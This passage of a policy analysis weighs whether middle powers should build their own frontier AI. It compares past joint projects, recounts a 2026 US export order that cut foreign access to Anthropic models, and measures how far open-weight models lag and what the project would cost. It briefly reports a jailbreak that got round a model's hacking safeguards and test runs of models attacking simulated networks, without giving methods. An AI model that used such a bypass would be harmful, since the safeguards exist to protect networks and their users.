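| Airbus | 1969 | Passenger service, 1974 | $18 billion in subsidised finance, by the US government's count | Overtook Boeing in deliveries in 2003 |
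| Galileo | 2002 | First services, 2016 | Estimated at over €3 billion; about €10 billion by 2020 | A working alternative to GPS, eight years late |
| Quaero | 2005 | No competing search engine | About €200 million | Ended in 2013 |

Six well-known cases are too few, and too carefully chosen, to estimate a probability from. They do suggest that joint projects can reach difficult technical goals, but none of the successful ones produced its main result in less than about five years, and Leicht's plan allows two.

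Airbus is the advocates' favourite precedent. Public AI notes that European governments joined forces because no single European company could compete with Boeing. Airliners stay in production for decades, which gave Airbus time to catch up, while a leading AI model may keep its lead for only a few months. Airbus also relied on American parts, including General Electric engines for its first aircraft. In 1972 the US government stopped General Electric from sharing the core of a military engine with the French company Snecma. It allowed the sharing the following year, and the engine the two companies developed together later powered the Airbus A320. This is encouraging for a coalition that needs Nvidia's chips. But the coalition would also have to rent coding agents from the companies it was trying to catch, whereas General Electric did not build airliners.

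Twelve European states founded CERN, whose members have shared the cost of expensive machines for seventy years. Its 1959 accelerator was briefly the most powerful in the world, partly because American physicists had explained a new way of focusing the beam to European visitors in 1952. AI companies guard such ideas. CERN also publishes its findings and does not compete for customers, so the United States had little reason to obstruct it. And when a discovery came a few years late, the delay gave no one power over Europe.

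Concorde's engineers had a target that stayed the same from 1962 to 1976, twice the speed of sound, and Britain and France could build the engines themselves. The aircraft met the target but found almost no buyers because it was noisy and used too much fuel. A frontier AI project would have a moving target and depend on foreign chips, and it too could end up without customers. Concorde also shows how a treaty can hold partners together. The British government wanted to leave the project in 1964, but the agreement had no exit clause.

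Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is the closest political parallel. Europe already had free use of the American GPS but built its own system because Washington could restrict the service. The Pentagon objected in 2001, and in 2004 the EU agreed to adjust Galileo's signals so that American forces could jam them without disrupting GPS. Private investors failed to agree on terms, and the project became publicly funded in 2007. Satellite navigation changed slowly enough that Galileo was still useful when it arrived, but an AI model eight years behind schedule could not compete with frontier models. Europe also still partly depended on American suppliers. In 2024, it launched four Galileo satellites with SpaceX because Russian rockets were no longer available and its own were not ready.

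Quaero was a French and German plan for a European answer to Google. The partners disagreed about what to build, and Germany left after less than two years to fund its own programme, Theseus. France continued with research on searching images, sound and video. Both countries could get the computers they needed, so Quaero failed under easier conditions than an AI coalition would face. But its budget was tiny beside Google's, so it is a better warning about underfunded projects than about one on the scale Leicht describes.

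Britain's atomic bomb is the clearest case of a country building something after an ally cut it off. Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, six years after the McMahon Act ended American cooperation. It needed no American parts, and some of its scientists had worked on the first bombs at Los Alamos. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device about 400 times as powerful. The British bomb was still useful as a deterrent because it could destroy a city. A weaker AI system may have no such value if it has to defend a network against a much better AI system.

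Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the United States restored nuclear cooperation with it the next year. By then Britain had shown that withholding the technology no longer achieved much, though the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also made Washington keener to work with its allies. In 1962 Britain agreed to buy American Polaris missiles to carry its warheads. Britain got better terms from the United States because it had its own programme, but it still relied on American technology.

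## Whether access to American AI can be relied on

Supporters of access deals think a middle power can rely on American AI if it bargains well, while supporters of a coalition project think it can't. Both sides cite the order of June 2026, which lasted 18 days.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted organisations that use it to find and fix security holes.

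On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that its researchers had found a jailbreak that bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Commerce Secretary's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

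The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by the Nigerian site News Times. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both for everyone. Its older models stayed available to foreigners.

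### A poor legal fit

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), privately tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using such grounds against foreigners from every country.

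It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the weights stay in the data centre and only the answer crosses the border. BIS said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that BIS doesn't have it yet.

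The Commerce Department could reply that access amounts to a transfer, because a foreign laboratory could use that access to distill the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. When a company gives compiled software to a foreign national inside the United States, the export rules do not treat that as an export, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

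The weakness of the legal case for the order gives allies little comfort, because such an order can take effect before a judge reviews it. Anthropic obeyed within hours, as most companies would when facing criminal penalties. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, eleven days after the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Such orders also need little approval within the government. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026), so the State Department, which is responsible for America's alliances, had no formal say.

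### What the government wanted

Kessler said the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller account the day after the order. He alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak, and that the administration had then reluctantly issued the controls.

Other explanations have weaker evidence. The White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a single unnamed source in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this in talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two more theories in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. One is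 that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission. The other is that the administration was continuing its quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of AI, which Sacks denied.

Anthropic tested the Amazon technique on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that finding is right, the order withheld from allies something they could have got from a Chinese supplier.

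The motive helps predict the next case. A company can repair a jailbreak, and a feud may end when the people involved leave office, but a settled policy of serving Americans first would be a lasting problem for every foreign customer. The way access was restored is better evidence of whether such a policy exists than the original letter.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, but Fable 5 stayed offline. More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy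 of the letter.

Commerce lifted the controls on both models four days later. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for this and later releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if "circumstances change". *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Spencer Fane, points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

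Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, so ordinary foreign customers regained access on the same day as Americans. A new filter blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless programming requests. Mythos 5 returned only to the American organisations, so foreign organisations in Anthropic's security programme had to wait longer. Anthropic continued to ask the government to allow access for others at home and abroad.

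### Allies and customers

The European Commission first responded that it was studying the practical consequences and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Reuters' *EU assesses impact of US AI restrictions on Anthropic models* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026) reported.

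G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Diplomats there talked with Lutnick about a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination and a plan for experts to study the effects of frontier AI, but the leaders were still discussing the scheme, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The EU also took its case to the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. Its cybersecurity agency was among those cut off, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

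The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to trace every internal tool that called either model, including tools bought from other vendors, and to identify which staff were foreign nationals. Spencer Fane recommended contracts that say who bears the loss when a government order takes a model away, and suppliers that can prove they can switch to another model. These are sensible precautions against losing one model, but they would not protect a company from an order that covers every American supplier.

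### A chokepoint or an off-switch

Froman thinks the United States has shown that it is willing and able to deny foreigners a leading model, and compares this with China's hold over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz. On this view, the quick reversal changes little because every government has now seen how easily Washington can deny access, as Afek Shamir of RAND Europe argues in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Kessler similarly told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the government's preferred procedure.

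In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, the economics newsletter Silicon Continent argues instead that the administration wanted to stop the model for everyone, including Americans, and used export controls because they were the easiest way to do it. Leicht gives the same account of the order but draws gloomier conclusions. Silicon Continent adds that the United States has no more control over AI models than over other software, and that Europeans have depended on Google's search, maps and email for twenty years and benefited from them.

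Events in the hours before the letter support the off-switch reading. Officials first asked Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily, which they would hardly have done if foreigners had been the target. They also had no domestic power to order a takedown. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for reviewing new models and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. A ban on allies also conflicted with Trump's programme to sell American AI abroad, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) noted.

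But this explains only the first two weeks. On 26 June the government could have approved organisations in London or Tokyo as well as in the United States, but it approved only American ones. Officials put their own country first once they could choose, whatever they had intended at the start.

The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks. During most of those twenty years, BIS's published position was that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Washington has used sanctions to stop some cloud services to Russia, but it did not claim a general power to license who could log in. Mayer Brown warns that the theory behind the June letter, if valid, may also cover other cloud products. Depending on software would then be as risky as depending on models, and riskier than Europeans had assumed. But governments have more reason to use such a power on a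 model that can break into computer networks than on an email service.

Silicon Continent's more persuasive point is that European customers give American companies a reason to lobby against a ban, as the data centres in Leicht's preferred deal would. Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations assume worldwide sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). This commercial incentive protects access to general-use models well. It offers less protection against limits on a specialised security model with only a few hundred users, because little revenue is at stake.

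Some of the conditions that ended the June ban quickly may also be absent next time. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so Americans lost the model too and had reason to complain. Shamir expected the ban to be short partly because Anthropic could not develop new models without its foreign staff, but the letter of 26 June solved that problem with an exemption. If AI companies learn to check nationality reliably, a government could keep foreign customers out for months with much less harm to its own economy. Silicon Continent expects restrictions to become more narrowly targeted as regulation matures, but this would help allies only if the restrictions target dangerous uses rather than foreign users.

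### The record since July

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. All the organisations with access to Mythos 5.1 were American. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official defended the request by saying "Because they’re American companies", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Britain was losing access it already had, since the institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June launch.

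The administration dropped the request within about two and a half weeks, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Washington had thus restricted a close ally's access twice in four months, each time with little warning, and relented in under three weeks. Although the restrictions were short, a hospital or a bank has to plan for the possibility of such interruptions.

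Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is more carefully drafted than the June letter: it is public, applies to the whole industry and names its target. It also covers hardware, which plainly falls under export law. This fits Silicon Continent's prediction. But the rule also extends American control over data centres in other countries, because their operators now have to satisfy the US government about whom they serve.

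On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that unreleased models, which nobody outside the laboratories can buy, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, are withholding the methods, and see no immediate threat to the public. On 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. US officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery is valid and affects algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

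Britain thus learned of the danger early through its alliance with Washington. A deal guaranteeing access to every model on sale to Americans would not have provided this information, because the models involved were not on sale. For a government worried about codes and cyber defence, the important gap may be between what the laboratories have and what they sell. To close it, the government would need an intelligence relationship or its own laboratory.

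New agreements among allies mostly deal with matters other than access to American AI. A partnership between the British and American defence ministries covers AI systems that work together and protect critical infrastructure, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) announced that Britain and Canada had renewed a pact on sharing information about AI risks and coordinating tests. In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks connected with China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Such agreements may build goodwill, but goodwill does not give an ally the right to use a model.

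### Three kinds of risk

Access to American AI can be unreliable for foreigners if the supply stops, if they get the models late or in a weaker form, or if the models come on worse terms. The events of 2026 provide much more evidence for some of these problems than for others, and a home-built model would not help equally with all of them.

| Risk | Nearest case in 2026 | Effect of a home-built model |
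|---|---|---|
| Total cut-off | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, though other American models stayed available | Removes the risk for every task the home model can do |
| Delayed or weaker versions | The Mythos models, which went to American organisations first | Helps only if it is better than what foreigners can still buy |
| Worse terms | Brussels having to negotiate with the White House | Limits how bad the terms can get |

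A total cut-off would be the most damaging scenario, but it has the least precedent. Even in June, Europeans could still use Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Shamir considers comparable to Fable. A country's own model would not have to be at the frontier to serve as a backup in a complete embargo, and the country could run it until the chips wore out. An open-weight model it had already downloaded would serve the same purpose without the cost of training.

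Delay is the risk with the most evidence behind it. By Shamir's count, the EU first got access to Mythos about two months after American organisations did. If a home-built model trailed the American frontier by six months, a country that waited two months for the American model would still be four months ahead of one that relied on its own. A coalition would gain only if its model trailed the frontier by less than the delay. This risk best supports Leicht's claim that a model below the frontier does not meet the need, and it is also the most expensive to guard against.

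Worse terms could mean higher prices, but also political demands or conditions on data. Fable 5 already comes with a requirement that Anthropic keep customers' data for 30 days, and Anthropic has promised to report malicious activity to the US government. These conditions apply to Americans too, though a foreign ministry may mind them more. Here even a mediocre alternative is useful, because it gives the customer somewhere else to go. Suppose that an American model is worth €100 million a year to a company, and that a home-built one is worth €70 million and costs €20 million to run. The company would gain €50 million from the home-built model, so it would pay no more than

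€100 million − (€70 million − €20 million) = €50 million

for the American one. Without the alternative, a supplier with no competitors could charge up to €100 million. Competition among American companies already keeps prices down, but it can't soften a condition that the US government imposes on all of them.

A modest national or open-weight model therefore protects against most of the first risk and some of the third. The expensive frontier project adds protection mainly against delay.

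### What would settle the question

No contract with an AI company could have stopped the June order, so a reliable guarantee would have to bind the US government. It could entitle a named ally to every model released to American firms, on the same day and for the same uses, and require Washington to give notice and reasons before making an exception. A president could easily abandon an agreement signed by a predecessor. A law passed by Congress would be harder to undo, and one that exempted allied countries from "is informed" letters on AI models would remove the tool Lutnick used in June.

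Congress could also make matters worse for allies by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce clear authority to do what it did in June, when its authority was doubtful. A court ruling that remote use is not an export would defeat Commerce's current legal theory, but the customer's lawsuit challenged controls that no longer exist, so a court may never decide the point.

Even a well-drafted guarantee would need to be tested, because governments are most likely to break promises when they are frightened. The most reassuring evidence would be a serious security scare in which Washington limited a model at home but gave allied hospitals, banks and power companies the same access as American ones. The most damaging would be an order that kept foreigners out of a general-purpose model for months while Americans went on using it. That hasn't happened yet. The June letter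 legally came close, because it barred only foreigners, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign.

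## Whether models a few months behind are good enough

If a slightly older model can do nearly everything a country needs, countries outside the United States don't have to reach the frontier, and losing an American supplier is much less frightening. Leicht thinks a domestic model that falls short of the frontier does not address the danger he describes, while Caudron thinks most office workers would hardly notice the difference. They disagree partly about how much a lag of a few months matters, and several groups now measure how long the lag is.

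### Counting the months

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) counts the days between the public's first access to a closed model with a given score and the release of an open-weight model with the same score. The scores come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

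Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A published model doesn't change, so its lag grows by a day each day until its developer replaces it. The previous version, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. Someone who ran only Kimi models would have been about 195 days behind by early November, just before the new release. Their average lag over that period was nearly five months, well above the 95 days at K3's release.

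Others apply the same idea to different tests. On a general index kept by Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures hacking skills with a separate Epoch index. Two government bodies, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. AISI published its first estimate in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and returned to the subject in December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

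| Measured by | Follower | Field | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Raschka, December | Amazon Ergo | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI, since January | Best open-weight models | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |
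| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | about 5 |

CAISI found GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, further behind in general than in hacking, so followers are not always weakest at hacking. The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the skill being tested. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, put the lag at four to six months on nine public benchmarks and at eight to ten months on eight benchmarks with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. DeepSeek V4 looked roughly level with the American frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but did worse on a suite that CAISI had fixed in advance. It trailed by about eight months overall on that suite, according to dig.watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

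The legal scholar Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, writes that informed observers used to discount the published lags for this reason, but that GLM-5.2 was different. Barczentewicz expected it could do most of the same programming tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though with more guidance and checking, and guessed that it was five to six months behind Fable and Mythos. The estimate is one user's impression, but it is close to what CAISI measured.

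Even a careful index can't measure a gap of a few months precisely. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159. The scores of GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, both fall within that range. The ranges for closed models are skewed in the same direction, so some of the error probably cancels out when models are compared, but the difference between a lag of four months and one of five is still too uncertain to base policy on.

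These figures also compare only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, two months before it put Fable 5 on general sale, and the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were found with models that are not for sale. If a laboratory uses a model for two months before selling it, a competitor that is three months behind the public release is five months behind the laboratory. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but a country that relies on published weights cannot use those models until they are released.

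### Where a few months decide the outcome

Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest that AISI has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol came after GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, and GPT-6 Astra was out by October, so at most six months separate the model that failed from the first that succeeded.

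A modest improvement can have this effect when a task has many steps and all of them must work. On a task with 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in 0.9<sup>32</sup>, or about 3%, of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed in 72%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also reports results on an easier AISI network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, about 60% as far as the best American models, which reached step 28.5. But it completed the whole attack only once in ten attempts, while the most reliable closed models completed it six or seven times.

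The Zero Energy result is weaker evidence about real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. It is better evidence of how much one generation of models can add. General scores do not always show such a jump. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index. In AISI's tests, however, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed like Mythos 5, a model from June, and neither completed the hardest network.

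Defenders benefit from a lead as well. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to anyone about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. A defender with only open-weight models would have started searching at the same time as the attackers. Barczentewicz, who had warned of this in June, argues that a short lead matters so much because defenders have to secure a whole system while an attacker needs only one hole.

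### Where they hardly matter

Once a model can do a job reliably, a better one adds little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of attempts, measured by how long a person would need. Closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months before open ones, but both could do shorter tasks. Running a payroll requires a success rate higher than 50%, so the tasks a business could safely hand to either kind of model are shorter.

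A model a few months behind is also cheaper on the tasks it can do. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, a closed model of similar ability released four months earlier. On hacking tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM $6.12. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the AI newsletter Interconnects expects companies to use open models more and more for repetitive work. But Interconnects also finds that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so older models become good enough for more work, but never for the newest and most profitable uses.

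Barczentewicz built a legal research system that relies on both small open-weight models and frontier models. The small models do much of the reading, while frontier models write the system's code and check the results. Frontier models also produce training data for smaller ones. Without access to frontier models, such a system would keep running, but improving it would become slower and more expensive. Barczentewicz adds that getting good work out of a weaker model can take so much expert time that the saving disappears.

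In construction and manufacturing, other delays are much longer than the lag. Even Germany's emergency gas terminals took ten months to build, longer than any lag in the table. Model quality does not yet hold most companies back either. In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, most did not report any effect of AI on operating profit. A company that has earned nothing from last year's models probably has more to gain from reorganising its work than from getting this month's model on time.

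### A fixed ratio and a growing gap

The cost of a lag also depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose that the useful output a country gets from AI doubles every *D* months, and that a follower always has what the leader had *L* months ago. The follower's output is then

2<sup>−*L*/*D*</sup>

times the leader's. If output doubles every six months, a follower three months behind has about 71% of the leader's output, and one six months behind has half. The table starts the leader at 100.

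| | Leader | Three months behind | Gap | Six months behind | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 71 | 29 | 50 | 50 |
| After one year | 400 | 283 | 117 | 200 | 200 |
| After two years | 1,600 | 1,131 | 469 | 800 | 800 |

The ratio between the leader's output and the follower's never changes, but after two years the gap is sixteen times as large. People who care about living standards can accept this, because the follower's output has also grown sixteenfold. The gap is more of a problem for a government that competes with the leader for things in fixed supply, such as advanced chips, because the leader can outbid it by a growing margin. Even so, a fixed ratio is a weaker threat than the one in Leicht's argument, where an early advantage helps the leader gain further advantages and the follower's share shrinks.

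The share would shrink if progress sped up. If output doubled every three months, a three-month lag would leave the follower with half of the leader's output instead of 71%. The blogger thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, closer than earlier Chinese models had been, but added that "the months are denser now". A follower's lag in months can therefore shrink even as its share of the leader's output falls.

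Mozilla's data on task length provide measured figures for the example. Open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and the length of the tasks closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so the leading closed model can manage tasks 1.74 times as long. But the doubling time for open models is only 3.9 months, and if both rates held, they would catch up in about eleven months. Task length is not the same as useful output, though, and AISI's results are less dramatic. The lag in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and by December that lag had "broadly held".

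### Leicht's dilemma

Leicht doubts that a government should pay for a fast follower, a developer that stays a roughly steady number of months behind the frontier. If Washington cuts off access to the best models, the follower's model is too weak for the uses that matter and its engineers have nothing to copy, while American laboratories pull further ahead with coding agents that nobody else can buy. If access stays open, a country can import better models for less money and spend the savings on putting them to use.

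He grants that followers weaken the American developers' bargaining position a little, and that they let firms train a model on confidential data without showing that data to a supplier. He would encourage such private companies through ordinary economic policy, but he objects to a large public project that aims for second place.

How much a closed frontier would hurt followers depends on how much they copy. Chinese laboratories' success is "really not a distillation story", according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, while The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at hacking. Few outsiders could use Mythos 5, and Fable 5's safeguards left them little to copy in hacking, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new AISI networks about five months later. This is only a partial test, because Moonshot's engineers could still study Fable 5 and its American competitors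 in every other field, which a complete closure would prevent.

Washington has most often imposed partial restrictions so far, and the dilemma leaves these out. When the government withholds only a specialised model, a follower can still keep up with the models that remain on sale, and a foreign bank that can't get Mythos can have something comparable within half a year. That is late in a field where months matter, but much better than never. But the bank doesn't need a European follower for this, because it can download a Chinese model.

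Barczentewicz argues that foreign suppliers would have less leverage over Europe if it could supply its own "good enough" models. Kimi and Ergo already provide much of this bargaining power at no development cost, so here too a publicly funded follower is worth only what it adds to them. It would add most if Beijing or Washington stopped companies from publishing weights. Mozilla's chief technology officer notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

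For access to frontier models, Barczentewicz favours hosting American companies' data centres in Europe, and wants them to serve American customers too. Cutting Europe off could then hurt Americans directly, but only if Europe retaliated by shutting the data centres down.

Military and intelligence work is harder to fit into the dilemma. Secret documents have to stay on machines the ministry controls, so it may be unable to use an American service even when one is available to buy. AISI lists two benefits of open-weight models here, that no data go back to the developer and that the developer can't change or withdraw the model. For translating intercepted messages or planning repairs, an older model on a closed network is better than a frontier model the ministry isn't allowed to use.

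The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would make a similar choice for the most sensitive public services. It sorts public-sector cloud and AI services into four levels and, by Barczentewicz's reading, effectively shuts American-owned providers out of the top one. Barczentewicz objects that Europe would be giving up the best AI in defence and intelligence, where a lag does most harm. Confidentiality and capability are both sound concerns, but they apply to different tasks within the same ministry. Its cyber defenders need the newest model they can get, while confidentiality matters more for its translators. If the ministry also distrusts Chinese weights, its best published alternative for confidential work is Ergo, which is six months behind. That lag is some reason to pay for a European model for such work.

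The alternative to a follower, as insurance, is a downloaded copy of a model, which costs almost nothing to obtain. Suppose again that output doubles every six months, and that all American and Chinese supplies stop when the copy is three months behind. The copy provides 71% of the leader's output at first, but only 18% a year later, when it is fifteen months behind. A follower that stayed three months behind would still provide 71%. The old copy does as much work as it did on the first day, so a hospital can keep using it to write letters and schedule operations. But the hospital's network has to withstand attacks that use newer models. A country that fears only a short interruption can therefore manage with a copy and the chips to run it. Protection against a long embargo requires a follower that keeps improving, although its engineers would have the least to learn from during one.

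## What it would cost in chips, power, money and people

Leicht divides the $500 billion for a frontier project into eight items, which makes the estimate possible to check. The amounts cover four years.

| Item | $ billion | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Company buyouts | 25 | About half of the middle powers' AI sector |
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | Three million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation |
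| Electricity | 3 | Power for the data centres |
| Grid and generation | 10 | Grid improvements and new power plants |
| Interim compute | 25 | Rented chips and government supercomputers until the data centres open |
| Staff | 65 | About 3,150 people |
| Foreign coding agents | 3 | Use of other companies' agents for 18 months |
| Domestic political support | 80 | Energy subsidies, payments to host regions and similar measures |
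| **Total** | **486–511** | |

Chips and data centres account for more than half of the total. A 10% error in that item would be larger than the electricity, grid and coding-agent items combined.

### Three million chips

Leicht's benchmark was the computing power that one leading American laboratory had already scheduled. The project would have fewer customers than that laboratory but might do more research, so he assumed it would need about as many chips.

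Leicht's figures come to $92,000–100,000 per installed chip, including its share of the building, cooling and cabling. At 5–6 gigawatts, that is $46–60 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt. Leicht deliberately estimates a higher cost because the coalition would have little experience building such sites and would be entering a crowded market.

Most other European figures are lower. The €1.3 trillion for 45 gigawatts that medianet reported is about $33 billion per gigawatt, at $1.14 to the euro. The EU's planned gigafactories would cost about $49,000 per chip. But announced prices are a poor guide. *France and the EU announced big AI investments*, a 2025 blog post, compares two planned French campuses of apparently similar size, one expected to cost up to five times as much as the other. The post explains the gap by saying that one price was a high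 estimate and the other a low one.

So Leicht's price per chip probably isn't too low, but his number of chips is more doubtful. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists agreements that give Anthropic up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, plus access to SpaceX's Memphis sites. Ten gigawatts at Leicht's prices would cost $460–600 billion and bring the whole budget to about $670–810 billion. Anthropic may take more than four years to fill that capacity. It will use much of it to serve customers, but a coalition that had lost its American suppliers would also have to serve hospitals, ministries and companies.

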